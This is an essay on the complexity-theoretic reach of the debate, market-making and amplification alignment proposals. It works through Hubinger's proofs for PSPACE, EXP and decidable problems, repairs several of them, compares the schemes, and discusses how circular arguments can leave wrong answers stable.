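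Hubinger was right about the logic, but the commenter also worried about a predictor that is right only most of the time. Suppose the predictor makes a fresh mistake on one question in a thousand, independently each time, and otherwise adds the subtotals it has. A list of 1,024 numbers depends on 2,047 answers, and the chance that none of them has a fresh mistake is about 13%. The arguments for longer lists would then usually contain an error, and the correct total would not reliably earn the predictor a lower loss. Hubinger replied that his results describe the limit of training on arbitrarily large amounts of data.

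The proof also depends on a judge who ignores everything except the two permitted forms. Shah described an adversary that claims to have sampled two of 100 numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. If this claim shifts the judge's answer even slightly, the adversary has a reason to make it. Hubinger expected that some further argument would undo the effect, such as a reminder that the strict procedure guarantees the right answer. For sums, the judge could follow that procedure. Shah doubted that people would find an equally safe procedure for most of the questions they want to ask.

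Shah did accept the complexity claim under its own conditions. He wrote that, in the limit, the scheme can solve any computable problem if the adversary can quote the predictor, the judge trusts the quotations, and training doesn't break.

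## How do the proofs get from NP to PSPACE and EXP?

Adding up a list is a problem in P, so Hubinger's summing proof shows how quotation works but doesn't take market-making past what a polynomial-time judge could do alone. To reach a larger class, the judge needs a way to break up questions as hard as any in that class. The judge can use the quantified formulas that debate settles to reach PSPACE, and Hubinger broke up the step-by-step history of a computation to reach EXP.

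### Removing one quantifier at a time

Hubinger gave no separate PSPACE proof for market-making, but his summing strategy also works for quantified formulas with little change. The judge first converts the PSPACE question into a quantified formula in polynomial time. For the original question, the judge then accepts only the argument "the answer is yes (or no) because the predictor's output for this formula is true (or false)".

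On the formulas themselves, the judge accepts three forms of argument:

1. For a formula with no variables left, such as (true or false) and (not true or not false): "The formula is true (or false), because working out the brackets gives that value."
2. For a formula that begins with ∃x: "The predictor answers a when true replaces x, and b when false replaces x, so the value is (a or b)."
3. For a formula that begins with ∀x: "The predictor answers a when true replaces x, and b when false replaces x, so the value is (a and b)."

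The judge asks the predictor the two quoted questions and combines the answers. Replacing a variable with a value barely changes the length of a formula, so the judge's work takes polynomial time.

An unexploitable predictor then gives every formula its correct value. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. If there are none, the judge can evaluate the formula directly, so the adversary can argue only for the correct value. If there are k, the two quoted formulas have k − 1 each, so by induction the predictor is right about both. The judge combines their values with "or" for ∃ and "and" for ∀, which is what the quantifiers mean, so the adversary can again argue only for the correct value. In both cases the adversary could move any incorrect forecast, so an unexploitable predictor must give the correct one.

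Take the formula ∀x ∃y: (x or y) and (not x or not y). It means that whatever value x has, some value of y makes both brackets true. It depends on six simpler formulas:

| Formula put to the predictor | Correct answer | What the judge checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x true, y true | False | The second bracket fails |
| x true, y false | True | Both brackets hold |
| x false, y true | True | Both brackets hold |
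| x false, y false | False | The first bracket fails |
| ∃y, with x true | True | (false or true) is true |
| ∃y, with x false | True | (true or false) is true |
| ∀x ∃y | True | (true and true) is true |

As in the summing example, if the predictor labels the whole formula false, the adversary can correct either that label or the label on one of the six simpler formulas.

In a debate over a formula with 100 variables, the judge sees one complete play, with a choice for every variable. A market-making judge given the same formula sees only two quoted answers, one for each value of the first variable, and relies on the predictor for everything below that step. The judge doesn't learn which later choices make the formula true, and never works out any brackets unless training poses one of the 2¹⁰⁰ formulas with no variables left.

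This leaves less evidence in any one transcript than in a debate, but it also removes a limit on length. A debate transcript has to contain every move of the play. Irving and colleagues' list of what PSPACE contains includes recursion over an exponentially large tree, provided that its depth is polynomial. In market-making, each transcript covers only one step, so a chain of quotations can be far longer than anything the judge could read. Hubinger's proof for EXP uses this extra length, but the argument for formulas does not, because its chains have only one link per variable.

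### The history of a computation as a table

Hubinger's proof, from July 2020, uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer, to describe computation. The machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a short list of rules gives the symbol to write in the cell, whether the head then moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all, and the next state. The machine halts when it enters the state "accept", meaning yes, or "reject", meaning no. For every problem in EXP, some Turing machine gives the right answer within an exponential number of steps.

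A very simple machine can check whether a row of 1s has even length. It starts in the state "even". Whenever it reads a 1, it writes an X over it, moves right and switches between "even" and "odd". When it reads a blank, it accepts if its state is "even" and rejects if its state is "odd". For the input 11, its history is:

| Step | State | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Position of the head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
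| 0 | even | 1 | 1 | blank | Cell 1 |
| 1 | odd | X | 1 | blank | Cell 2 |
| 2 | even | X | X | blank | Cell 3 |
| 3 | accept | X | X | blank | Cell 3 |

A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would have a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. A single row could have about 2¹⁰⁰ entries, because the machine may reach a new cell at every step, so even one row would be too long to show the judge. Hubinger's judge asks only for single entries, each identified by a step number i and a distance j from the head, positive to the right and negative to the left.

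The judge accepts one kind of argument for each kind of question. With two small repairs that I come to below in the discussion of the written proof, they are:

| Question | Argument the judge accepts |
| --- | --- |
| What is the answer to the problem? | Yes (or no), because the predictor gives state s and symbol x at step i, and the rule for s and x leads to "accept" (or "reject") |
| What are the state and the symbol under the head at step 0? | The starting state and the first symbol of the input |
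| What are the state and the symbol under the head at a later step i? | The result of applying the machine's rule to the predictor's answers for step i − 1: the state, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side of it |
| What symbol is at distance j at step 0? | The symbol that the input has there, or a blank |
| What symbol is at distance j at a later step i? | By the predictor's answer for step i − 1, the machine's rule moved the head by h (−1, 0 or 1). If j + h = 0, the answer is the symbol the rule wrote. Otherwise it is the predictor's answer for distance j + h at step i − 1 |

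The symbols on either side of the head matter because the head may move onto one of them. The answers are states and symbols rather than probabilities, so the proof uses the free-text version of the scheme in *AI safety via market making*, with one argument per question.

In the example, suppose the question is about the state and the symbol under the head at step 2. The adversary quotes the predictor's answers for step 1: the state is "odd", the head reads 1, an X is on its left and a blank is on its right. The rule for "odd" and 1 writes an X, moves right and changes the state to "even", so at step 2 the machine is in state "even" and reads a blank. The judge only has to check this one rule and doesn't need the rest of the table.

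At step 2, the head has just moved by h = 1. For the symbol at distance j = −1, j + h = 0, so this is the cell the head just left, and the answer is the X that the machine wrote there. For j = −2, j + h = −1, so the adversary quotes the predictor's answer for distance −1 at step 1, which is also X.

For the original problem, the adversary picks step 2 and quotes the predictor's answer, "even" and blank. The rule for this pair leads to "accept", so the answer is yes. The judge doesn't have to know when the machine will halt, because the adversary chooses the step. The amplification version of the proof has no adversary, so the judge computes a number certain to exceed the running time and asks for the state at that step. This works because a machine that has halted stays in its final state.

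### Why the questions stay short

In binary, 2¹⁰⁰ is a 1 followed by 100 zeros, so a step number up to 2¹⁰⁰ needs at most 101 bits. More generally, if a machine runs for at most 2^(n³) steps on an input of n symbols, its step numbers need at most n³ + 1 bits, which a polynomial-time judge can read.

The distances also take few bits to write. A question about the head depends only on distances −1 and 1 at the step before, and each further step back changes the distance by at most one. After 2¹⁰⁰ steps back, the distance is at most 2¹⁰⁰, so it needs at most 101 bits and a sign.

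For a machine that runs for 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a step number could need 2ⁿ + 1 bits, too many for the judge to read. Hubinger has the judge give an empty text as the answer to any question too long to read, so the proof stops at EXP.

### The induction

Hubinger left out the proof that the predictor is right about the table's entries, calling it straightforward but very tedious. The proof is fairly short if you keep track of the distances.

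Let B be the largest number the judge will read. The claim is that an unexploitable predictor is right about every entry for which i plus the size of j is at most B, where the state and the symbol under the head count as distance 0.

At step 0, the judge can check the answer against the input, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at step i − 1. Every argument about step i quotes entries from step i − 1 whose distance is larger by at most one, so the step number plus the distance is still at most B. By the induction hypothesis, the quoted answers are right, and the judge checks the rule that turns them into the new entry. Only the correct answer has an acceptable argument, so an unexploitable predictor must give it.

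The limit on the total handles entries at the edge of the table. An entry at the greatest readable distance might depend on one a cell further away, which the judge would refuse to read. Entries at the edge may therefore be wrong, but nothing within the limit uses them.

The proof must still show that the predictor answers the original problem correctly. The machine halts within B steps, so the adversary can make an acceptable argument from at least one step. If several steps provide acceptable arguments, they all support the same answer, because the machine never leaves its final state. The predictor must therefore give that answer.

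### What exponential depth adds

EXP contains PSPACE, so this proof covers every PSPACE problem too, and the theorem doesn't need the separate argument for formulas. The two strategies still differ in how far the judge's trust has to stretch:

| | Sum of 1,024 numbers | Formula with 100 variables | Computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers quoted in one argument | 2 | 2 | At most 3 entries of the table beyond the state |
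| Longest chain of quotations | 10 | 100 | About 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Questions that must have right answers | 2,047 | About 2¹⁰¹ | About 2²⁰⁰ |

The formula and the computation both depend on exponentially many answers, but the chain has length 100 for the formula and about 2¹⁰⁰ for the computation.

Debate's method of halving a computation fails when the memory is exponential, even if Alice states only the cells that affect the answer. A symbol depends on only a few cells one step earlier, but it can depend on 2k + 1 cells k steps earlier. At the midpoint of a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ cells. If the debaters went back one step at a time instead, the debate would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ turns.

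The EXP proof needs both a long chain and questions about one cell at a time. Hubinger's first proof for amplification also followed a machine one step at a time, possibly for exponentially many steps, but every question contained the whole tape, so the tape had to stay short and the proof reached only PSPACE.

It also needs "polynomial time" to mean polynomial in the length of the original problem, which is how Hubinger measures the judge's time even when the judge is answering a question far down the chain. If the limit depended instead on the length of the question the judge is reading, each question could contain the whole tape and be one cell longer than the last, and the judge would still have time to read it. The same induction would then work for any machine that halts, however much memory it used, so the scheme would reach every decidable problem.

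If the original problem fixes the limit, strategies of this kind can't go beyond EXP. The judge can read only exponentially many different questions. If every argument quotes questions that come earlier in some fixed order, an exponential-time program can answer them all correctly, starting with the questions that need no quotation.

### Repairs to the written proof

Hubinger wrote that he was reasonably confident in his proofs, though he was not a complexity theorist and suspected that many were uglier than necessary. He used Turing machines throughout because he wasn't sure he understood the standard hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP.

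Two details of his EXP proof need correcting. His machine starts with an empty tape, and a fixed machine that starts this way gives the same answer whatever the input is. The fix is to write the input on the tape at step 0, as in the table of arguments above, or to build it into the machine's rules.

The other detail is the symbol in the cell that the head has just left. In the amplification version, which Hubinger says uses the same strategy for the table's entries, the judge gives the symbol that was there before the step. Turing machines normally write before they move, so this answer leaves out the symbol the machine has just written. In the example, the entry at distance −1 at step 2 would be 1 instead of X. The judge should give the new symbol, which the rule supplies.

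Neither correction changes the result. A commenter also sketched an EXP proof for amplification that numbers the cells from a fixed point on the tape, so distances don't have to be recalculated as the head moves. Each question is about what a given cell contains at a given time and whether the head is there. The answer again depends on a small, fixed number of answers about earlier times.

Another commenter found proofs of this sort less compelling than the original proof for debate because they simulate Turing machines, and the commenter didn't expect any of the schemes to work that way in practice. Debate's proof narrows down a disagreement, much as a real debate is supposed to. The complaint is fair for the EXP proof, since no one will ask a deployed model for the symbol in a distant cell of a tape. It applies less to the argument for formulas, which follows the same tree of choices as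 the debate proof.

### When the adversary offers no valid argument

A more serious gap is what the judge says when the adversary offers nothing acceptable. Hubinger specifies this only for questions that are too long to read. For all others, he lists only the arguments that the judge listens to.

Suppose the judge answers "no" by default, and the right answer to some question is yes. The predictor gives "yes" a probability of p, and the adversary can make one argument. A valid argument brings the judge to "yes" and earns the adversary 1 − p. Nonsense leaves the judge at "no" and earns p. The adversary therefore does better with nonsense when p is above 0.5 and with the valid argument when p is below 0.5. The only equilibrium is at p = 0.5, with the adversary giving the valid argument half the time. The predictor's best forecast is then 50%, even though the judge has a good strategy for recognising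 the right answer.

In this situation, the adversary can move every forecast, so no predictor is unexploitable. The claim that any unexploitable predictor answers correctly is then only vacuously true.

One remedy is for the judge to fall back on the predictor's first forecast when an argument is invalid. Such an argument then doesn't change the forecast and earns no reward, while a valid one still earns a reward whenever the forecast is wrong. The correct answer becomes the only stable one, as the proof requires.

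Alternatively, the judge could construct the valid argument without the adversary. For an entry in the table, the judge would ask the predictor for a few entries from the step before and apply the machine's rule. For the original problem, the judge can compute a limit on the running time, as in the amplification version. The adversary is then unnecessary, and the predictor learns to imitate a judge who consults the predictor. This is amplification, which helps explain why the same proof works for both schemes.

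### An adversary that earns nothing

If the judge falls back on the first forecast, the adversary earns no reward once the predictor is right about everything. Hubinger noted that the adversary is still essential, because it ensures that the predictor has only one optimal way to behave.

Without an adversary, the judge would always repeat the forecast, so the predictor would have zero loss for any confident answer, even if it called a true formula false. With an adversary, a false answer would lead to a loss, because a valid argument would change the judge's mind and make the forecast wrong. Only the correct answer has no such argument against it.

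The proof therefore depends on what the adversary would do if the predictor made a mistake, even though there are no mistakes to exploit at equilibrium. Against a perfect predictor, an adversary that could no longer find valid arguments would earn zero reward, the same as a perfect adversary.

### Right answers on every entry

The induction requires the predictor to be right about every entry that the answer depends on. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps has about 2²⁰⁰ such entries, or about 10⁶⁰. If developers trained the predictor on a trillion entries, they would cover about one in 10⁴⁸.

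The theorem assumes that the predictor is exactly optimal on every entry. A very low average loss is a much weaker condition, because the predictor can make one exploitable mistake and incur no loss on the answers that depend on it, as with the wrong subtotal in the summing example. With the input 11, for instance, if the predictor wrongly gives the state at step 1 as "even", the judge relies on that and concludes that the machine rejects. This matches the predictor's forecast, so the predictor incurs no loss on that answer.

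The same thing can happen in a table with 10⁶⁰ entries. If training sampled them all equally often, one exploitable entry would add only about 10⁻⁶⁰ of its own loss to the average, so developers could not detect it from the average loss. The predictor could still give the wrong final answer, with every later entry in the chain consistent with the mistake.

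## What do pointers add, and how does the reach compare with that of other schemes?

The proof stops at EXP because the judge won't read a question longer than a polynomial limit. In a comment on *AI safety via market making*, just after the summing proof, Hubinger first wrote that the argument should extend to R, the class of all decidable problems. When he worked out the details in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he reached R only for a version of the scheme that allows pointers in texts.

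A pointer can refer to text of any length, and that text may contain other pointers. The judge can follow a pointer and read a little of the text, or include the pointer in a new text, without reading everything it refers to. Hubinger allows pointers in the questions, the arguments and the answers.

### The tape as a linked list

In the EXP proof, each question is about a single entry because a whole tape would be too long to read. With pointers, one question can refer to the whole tape. The question contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head, a pointer to the tape to the left of the head, and a pointer to the tape to its right. These four items make up a configuration, and the question is whether the machine will eventually accept or reject from there.

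Each side of the tape is a linked list, in which every item holds one symbol and a pointer to the next item further from the head. Suppose the machine writes an X and moves right. The X becomes the first item of a new left-hand list, followed by a pointer to the old one. The first symbol of the right-hand list is now under the head, and the rest of that list is the new right-hand list. The judge handles two items in this move, however long the tape is.

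For the original problem, the judge accepts only the argument "the answer is yes (or no) because the predictor says yes (or no) for the starting configuration". As in the EXP proof, the starting tape must contain the input, which Hubinger's version leaves out. For a configuration, the judge accepts two forms of argument:

1. "The answer is yes (or no), because the machine's next step leads to 'accept' (or 'reject')."
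2. "The answer is yes (or no), because the machine's next step leads to this new configuration, and the predictor says yes (or no) for that one."

The machine that checks whether a row of 1s has even length passes through three configurations on the input 11 before it halts:

| Steps left | State | Under the head | Left-hand list | Right-hand list | What the judge checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
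| 3 | even | 1 | empty | 1 | One step leads to the row below |
| 2 | odd | 1 | X | empty | One step leads to the row below |
| 1 | even | blank | X, X | empty | One step leads to "accept" |

The proof uses induction on the number of steps left before the machine halts. If one step is left, the judge can see how the machine will halt, so the adversary can argue only for the correct answer. If k steps are left, the next configuration has k − 1 left, and by induction the predictor is right about it. The judge checks that this configuration comes next, so again the only acceptable argument gives the correct answer. An unexploitable predictor must therefore be right about every configuration from which the machine halts. For a decidable problem, these include the starting configuration for every input.

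Hubinger presented this proof before the one for EXP because it is much simpler. Each argument quotes a single answer, and a computation of T steps depends on about T answers, compared with about T² in the EXP proof. The proof guarantees nothing for a configuration from which the machine would run forever, because the induction starts from the last step and such a run has none. It therefore covers the decidable problems but not the halting problem.

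### What has no size limit

One of the decidable problems outside EXP is whether a program of n symbols halts within 2^(2ⁿ) steps. For a program of ten symbols, the limit is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. If the program fills a new cell at every step up to the limit, the tape will hold about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The judge still handles only two items per question, but the predictor has to answer as if it had read the entire tape.

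The pointers can't stay short either, because an address of b bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ places. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, noted in 2025 that such pointers may need any number of bits, so the judge can't read one in full. The proof avoids this problem by letting the judge copy, follow or compare a pointer in a single step, whatever its length. Irving thought the idea was simple but the result rather silly, since no computer will have an unlimited internal state.

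Suppose instead that pointers have polynomial length and each question has its own memory. That memory can hold exponentially many cells, so the same induction covers every problem that a machine can solve with exponential memory. This class, EXPSPACE, contains NEXP but is strictly smaller than R. Short pointers would therefore still extend the scheme's theoretical reach, although nobody could build an exponentially large memory for long questions.

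In a summary he drafted for his newsletter, Rohin Shah specified that the pointers must be tamper-proof. Otherwise, the adversary could change the text behind a pointer after the judge had checked the step, and the quoted answer would be about a different tape.

### The corrected ranking

Hubinger's list of 22 July 2020 ranks the schemes as follows:

| Class | Schemes with a proof that they access it |
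| --- | --- |
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market-making; amplification without pointers; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market-making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

In imitation learning, the model copies the judge's own answers. In approval-based amplification, the judge works out an answer with the model's help, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to the judge's. Recursive reward modelling adds another model, which learns to predict the judge's scores, and trains the main model to maximise the predicted score.

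Market-making was the only scheme at EXP for the six days before this correction, and Hubinger had called its proof particularly notable for that reason. In any of the three other schemes at EXP, an optimal model answers the problems in these proofs as the judge would with that model's help. The judge can therefore use the same table of states and symbols in all of them.

### Comparing like with like

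The ranking seems to put market-making ahead of debate, but only market-making lets its judge ask the trained model further questions. This difference was easy to miss. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had to reread the proofs and talk to Hubinger before accepting that the judge needed such queries.

Without these queries, market-making falls to about NP, according to Shah's analogy, while plain debate reaches PSPACE without any.

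A debate judge can get comparable access through cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed it in *Writeup*, a 2020 OpenAI report.

The extra reach comes from making a debater commit to a text that is too long to write down. Suppose Alice claims that a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables is satisfiable. A small circuit describes the formula, so anyone who knows the number of a bracket can quickly find out what is in it. Alice's certificate would have to list 2¹⁰⁰ values, which the judge could never read. The debate instead goes as follows:

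1. Bob names the number of a bracket that he thinks Alice's values make false.
2. The judge uses the circuit to find the three variables in that bracket.
3. The judge asks three separate copies of Alice for one value each, telling each copy only the number of its variable.
4. The judge substitutes the three values and checks the bracket.

Alice can't choose values to suit the bracket, because no copy of her knows which bracket Bob has named. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form one fixed list of values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every list fails in some bracket, and Bob can name that bracket. If the formula is satisfiable, Alice can use a list that never fails. Deciding whether formulas like this are satisfiable is among the hardest problems in NEXP, so debate with cross-examination accesses the whole class.

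This method doesn't carry over directly to market-making. Alice looks for a good list in order to win, but the predictor is rewarded only for forecasting the judge. If the judge accepts whatever value the predictor gives for a variable, the predictor has no loss on questions about those values, even if its list is bad. The adversary could then point to a failed bracket and convince the judge that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Neither of Hubinger's lists includes his own version of market-making with cross-examination.

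Pointers also help debate. In 2025, Irving described a form of debate in which the two sides commit to a two-dimensional table of unlimited size. They share pointers into the table and can move a pointer along a row or column, and the judge can verify each move. The table can hold the full history of any computation, so this form of debate reaches every decidable problem too.

| What the judge may use | Debate | Market-making |
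| --- | --- | --- |
| The transcript alone | PSPACE | NP, by Shah's analogy |
| Also the trained models' answers to separate questions | At least NEXP | At least EXP |
| Also pointers | At least R | At least R |

Market-making has not been proven to reach further than debate at any level when both have the same access. Hubinger's ranking places market-making ahead because it compares market-making that uses queries with debate that doesn't.

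A commenter said that debate could reach R under assumptions as strong as those for market-making. Hubinger replied that his induction for debate had failed because of the polynomial limit on what the judge can evaluate, though relaxing this limit might take debate further. His reply is right if the judge sees only the transcript. But if the judge may also ask what a trained debater answers for the machine's next configuration, each debate has to settle only one step, and the induction on the number of remaining steps works as it does for market-making.

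### Differences that nobody has proved

Even without these differences in access, parts of the ranking depend on conjecture. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than EXP, or that EXP is larger than PSPACE. All three could therefore be the same class, in which case the schemes in the three middle rows of Hubinger's table would have the same proven reach. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely.

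The entries also don't all mean the same thing, since plain debate reaches exactly PSPACE, while EXP is only a lower bound for market-making. Strategies whose arguments don't quote questions in a fixed order might do better. Hubinger gave no upper bound for the scheme as a whole, and there has been little later work that might have supplied one. The Alignment Forum's tag page for *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists only three posts, including the original proposal.

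### Do the proofs survive a black box?

Irving proposed another way to judge these results in 2025. He argued that a complexity result matters for human judges only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when every party can consult the same black box. The black box stands for something like human judgement. We can ask a person whether a plan is acceptable, but we can't write their judgement as a logical formula and do algebra on it.

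Some famous results fail this test. Complexity theorists have proved that a model with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. The judge may use random numbers, and the model need not be honest. The method turns a logical formula into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge then tests the model's claims by giving the variables other values, such as 5.

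Suppose part of the formula is "this person would approve of the plan", where each variable records whether the plan includes some feature. The person can judge a plan with or without a new road, but not one in which the variable for the road equals 5. The method therefore fails when the formula contains a black box like this. The debate proof still works because Alice and Bob only choose between true and false, which leaves the judge with one complete plan to ask the person about.

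Hubinger's proofs don't address relativisation, so whether the market-making results relativise has to be inferred from how the proofs work. The strategy for quantified formulas relativises easily, because the judge consults the black box once every variable has a value, and the rest of the induction is unchanged.

The EXP proof takes more care. In the original proof, each entry of the table depends on only a few entries from the step before. But a machine with access to a black box can write a question on a separate tape and enter a special state called "ask". The reply determines its next state, which therefore depends on every symbol of the question.

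If the question has polynomial length, this causes no problem. The adversary can quote the predictor's answer for each symbol of the question, and the judge can send the question to the black box and check the reply. The arguments become longer but remain readable, and the induction still works with a larger limit on distances.

The proof fails if the question to the black box is exponentially long. An exponential-time machine could ask about a row of 2ⁿ ones, which the judge could never do. If the black box's reply to that one question changes, the judge behaves exactly as before, so the losses and the optimal predictors stay the same. But the right answer changes, so the predictors can't be right in both cases. Changing the judge's strategy can't help, and the same argument applies to debate, with or without cross-examination.

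The restriction to short questions matters little for human judges, because nobody can give an opinion on a text too long to read. With the same restriction, the R proof relativises too, because the judge can follow the pointers, copy out a question of polynomial length and consult the black box. For longer questions, the black box would have to accept a pointer and read the text behind it, which a computer program might be able to do but a person could not.

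So market-making passes Irving's test for questions that a person could read. He called the test a heuristic and said that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. A black box that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the models' own intuition.

Irving had already written in 2022 that "market making = R" probably wasn't the right theorem once one allowed for further obstacles, though he had no formal model of this intuition. If the inference above is correct, a failure to relativise can't be the main reason for his doubt. He named one practical limit that Hubinger's version leaves out, the amount of human data available. He thought a version that accounted for this limit might reach a smaller class but be more useful.

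## Can wrong answers support each other in a circle?

The proofs of market-making's reach all require the quoted questions to be simpler than the one they help answer, down to cases the judge can check without help. For example, the sum of a list can be worked out from the sums of shorter lists.

In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Shah pointed out that nothing in the scheme guarantees such an order. Suppose the predictor answers "What is 8 − 5?" with 2 and "What is 2 + 5?" with 8. The adversary can justify the 2 by quoting the 8, because if 2 + 5 were 8, then 8 − 5 would be 2, and it can justify the 8 by quoting the 2 in the same way. Both answers are wrong, but each follows from the other by valid algebra. Any real judge can subtract 5 from 8, so Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check the rearrangement but not the result.

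### Many predictors that no argument can move

To see how bad this can get, suppose the judge accepts only two forms of argument:

1. "y − 5 = x, because the predictor says that x + 5 = y."
2. "x + 5 = y, because the predictor says that y − 5 = x."

A predictor that gets all these sums right is unexploitable. But so is a predictor that treats every 5 in these questions as a 6, or as a 4:

| Predictor | 2 + 5 | 7 − 5 | 3 + 5 | 8 − 5 |
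| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Treats 5 as 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Treats 5 as 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The predictor that treats 5 as 6 answers 2 when asked for 8 − 5. To argue for some answer x, the adversary must find that the predictor gives 8 for x + 5. The predictor computes this as x + 6, so it gives 8 only when x is 2. The same is true of every other question, and of any number in place of 6, so infinitely many predictors are unexploitable and only one of them is right.

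The losses don't distinguish the predictors either, because the judge ends up agreeing with each one's forecasts. Hubinger's definition of access requires every optimal model to be right, so this judge's strategy fails even though one optimal model gets everything right.

Which predictor training arrives at may then depend on accidents such as the order of the questions. Suppose the predictor starts out right that 8 − 5 = 3 and 7 − 5 = 2, but wrong that 2 + 5 = 8. If training poses 2 + 5 first, the adversary can quote 7 − 5 = 2 and correct the error. If training poses 8 − 5 first, the adversary can quote 2 + 5 = 8 and replace a correct answer with a wrong one. (Some judges leave the predictor with no stable forecast at all, which is a separate problem.)

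### Can the judge insist on simpler questions?

Hubinger replied that, at least in theory, the judge can prevent circular quotations for any computable claim. One way is shown in his proof for decidable problems, where each quotation brings the computation one step closer to halting, so the chain can't return to where it started. For 2 + 5, the judge could accept "2 + 5 = 7, because the predictor's answer for 2 + 4 is 6, and one more than 6 is 7", then a similar argument for 2 + 4, and so on down to 2 + 1.

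Shah doubted that a real judge could do this. He compared it to the claim that a person could, in theory, provide a reward that captures everything they want. The construction also needs a program that computes the answer, and people rarely have one.

Another commenter thought the judge could do without a strict rule, as long as a plain forward calculation persuades them more than a detour does. In the commenter's example, the last number on a list is 12 and the predictor gives 143 as the sum of the others, so the adversary can argue for a total of 155. In an invented example of a detour, the adversary could have earlier argued for 160 by adding a 20 to the end of the same list, getting 180 from the predictor, and subtracting the 20. Each argument relies on one of the predictor's answers and one small calculation. But a judge who understands the training will know that a partly trained predictor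 is more likely to be right about a shorter list, and should prefer 155. Correct answers would then spread from easy cases to harder ones.

This still relies on the judge recognising which question is simpler. The commenter accepted that the idea is much less natural where there is no obvious notion of a simpler case. Shah said this was his main point and he should probably have chosen an example outside arithmetic.

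History has many such cases. Suppose a chronicle describes a battle. The adversary cites the predictor's answer that the chronicle is reliable as evidence that the battle happened, and cites the predictor's answer that the battle happened as evidence that the chronicle is reliable. Neither question is simpler than the other. The judge could allow arguments about battles to quote answers about chronicles but not the reverse. This would break the circle, but it would also stop the adversary from using a well-documented battle to show that a chronicle is unreliable.

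A historian would look for evidence outside the circle, such as weapons buried at the site. Shah himself suggested that such evidence might make the problem unimportant in practice. There are usually a huge number of ways to argue for a true claim, and a false answer survives only if the predictor's errors block all of them. If there were twenty such arguments and each independently had a one-in-two chance of failing, all twenty would fail about once in a million times.

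The argument is weakest where it assumes the quoted answers are independent, because the same neural network supplies all of them. A predictor that relies on a bad chronicle will probably also rely on later histories that copied from it. Shah and Hubinger both said they would like to see experimental results. Gho and colleagues don't provide them, because their adversary didn't use quotation.

### How debate exposes a circle

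In a debate, the judge sees the whole argument in one transcript. If Alice defends 8 − 5 = 2 by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends that by claiming that 8 − 5 = 2, Bob can point out that her argument is circular. In market-making, the two steps belong to separate questions, and each looks valid on its own.

A market-making adversary could query the predictor with both questions and show the circle in a single argument. But the judge described above would ignore this argument, because it has neither of the permitted forms. A more flexible judge would learn that the 2 has no real support, but not that the right answer is 3.

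Shah leaned towards thinking debate would be all right, though he said he had barely thought about it. The obvious difficulty is a circle of arguments too long to fit in the transcript. He hoped this would lead to a stalemate rather than a win for the debater arguing in a circle, and that fairly short debates could resolve most of the questions we care about. He also hoped that debater would lose to an opponent who said early on that the debate couldn't be decided in the time allowed.

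Another proposal was that a debater give up some score each time they pursue a disputed claim a level deeper, and that the judge trust a claim by default only if both debaters agree on it. *Writeup* describes structured debates in which the debaters already choose one claim to focus on in the next round, and the judge's opinion of the final, very narrow claim settles the debate.

Suppose a debater gains 10 points for winning and gives up 1 point for each level. An honest debater whose claim is three levels above something the judge can check will give up 3 points, gain 10 and finish 7 ahead. A debater whose claim has only circular support can keep giving up points without ever reaching anything the judge can check, and so loses. The honest opponent can give a different answer and wait, without giving up points to expose the circle. If neither side gives up any points, the judge sees two unsupported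 answers and trusts neither.

The commenter who proposed this expected it to also handle endless chains of argument that never repeat. An answer supported only by an endless chain would lose to one with finite support and draw with one that has no support. It's hard to see how market-making could penalize such chains, because the adversary never commits to an answer and a chain of quotations spans many separate questions.

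Debate can have more than one stable outcome. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) describes a game where a debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and loses 2 points when the opponent makes one. Honest play is stable in this game, but if every argument, true or false, has some rebuttal that initially convinces the judge, other ways of playing may be stable too.

### Amplification and the limits of a countdown

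Amplification shares market-making's weakness. Its ideal limit, HCH, is a tree of copies of one person, in which each copy can pass sub-questions to further copies. Shah gave an example with a budget that falls at every step:

1. The first copy has to answer "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3, and asks a second copy "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The second copy has a budget of 2, and asks a third copy "What is 100 + 100?"
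3. The third copy has a budget of 1 and answers "150".

The wrong answer goes back up the chain, so the first copy also gives 150. As long as the copies keep splitting the question this way, a larger budget makes the chain longer without improving the answer. The countdown guarantees that the chain ends, but not that it ends with something a copy can check. The repetition goes undetected because the copies lower down don't receive the questions given to the copies above them.

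Debate also has a countdown, in the number of steps left. When abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked what rule the judge should follow, Christiano's answer depended on that number. With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 steps are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that each side could have defended its statements in a debate of N steps. Christiano said that what the judge can infer from this was basically the open research question.

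Hubinger agreed that amplification needs sub-questions that are actually smaller. Without them, he wrote, HCH can have several fixed points, which are sets of answers that the copies would keep giving if they relied on one another. Whatever selects among the fixed points could then strongly influence the final result.

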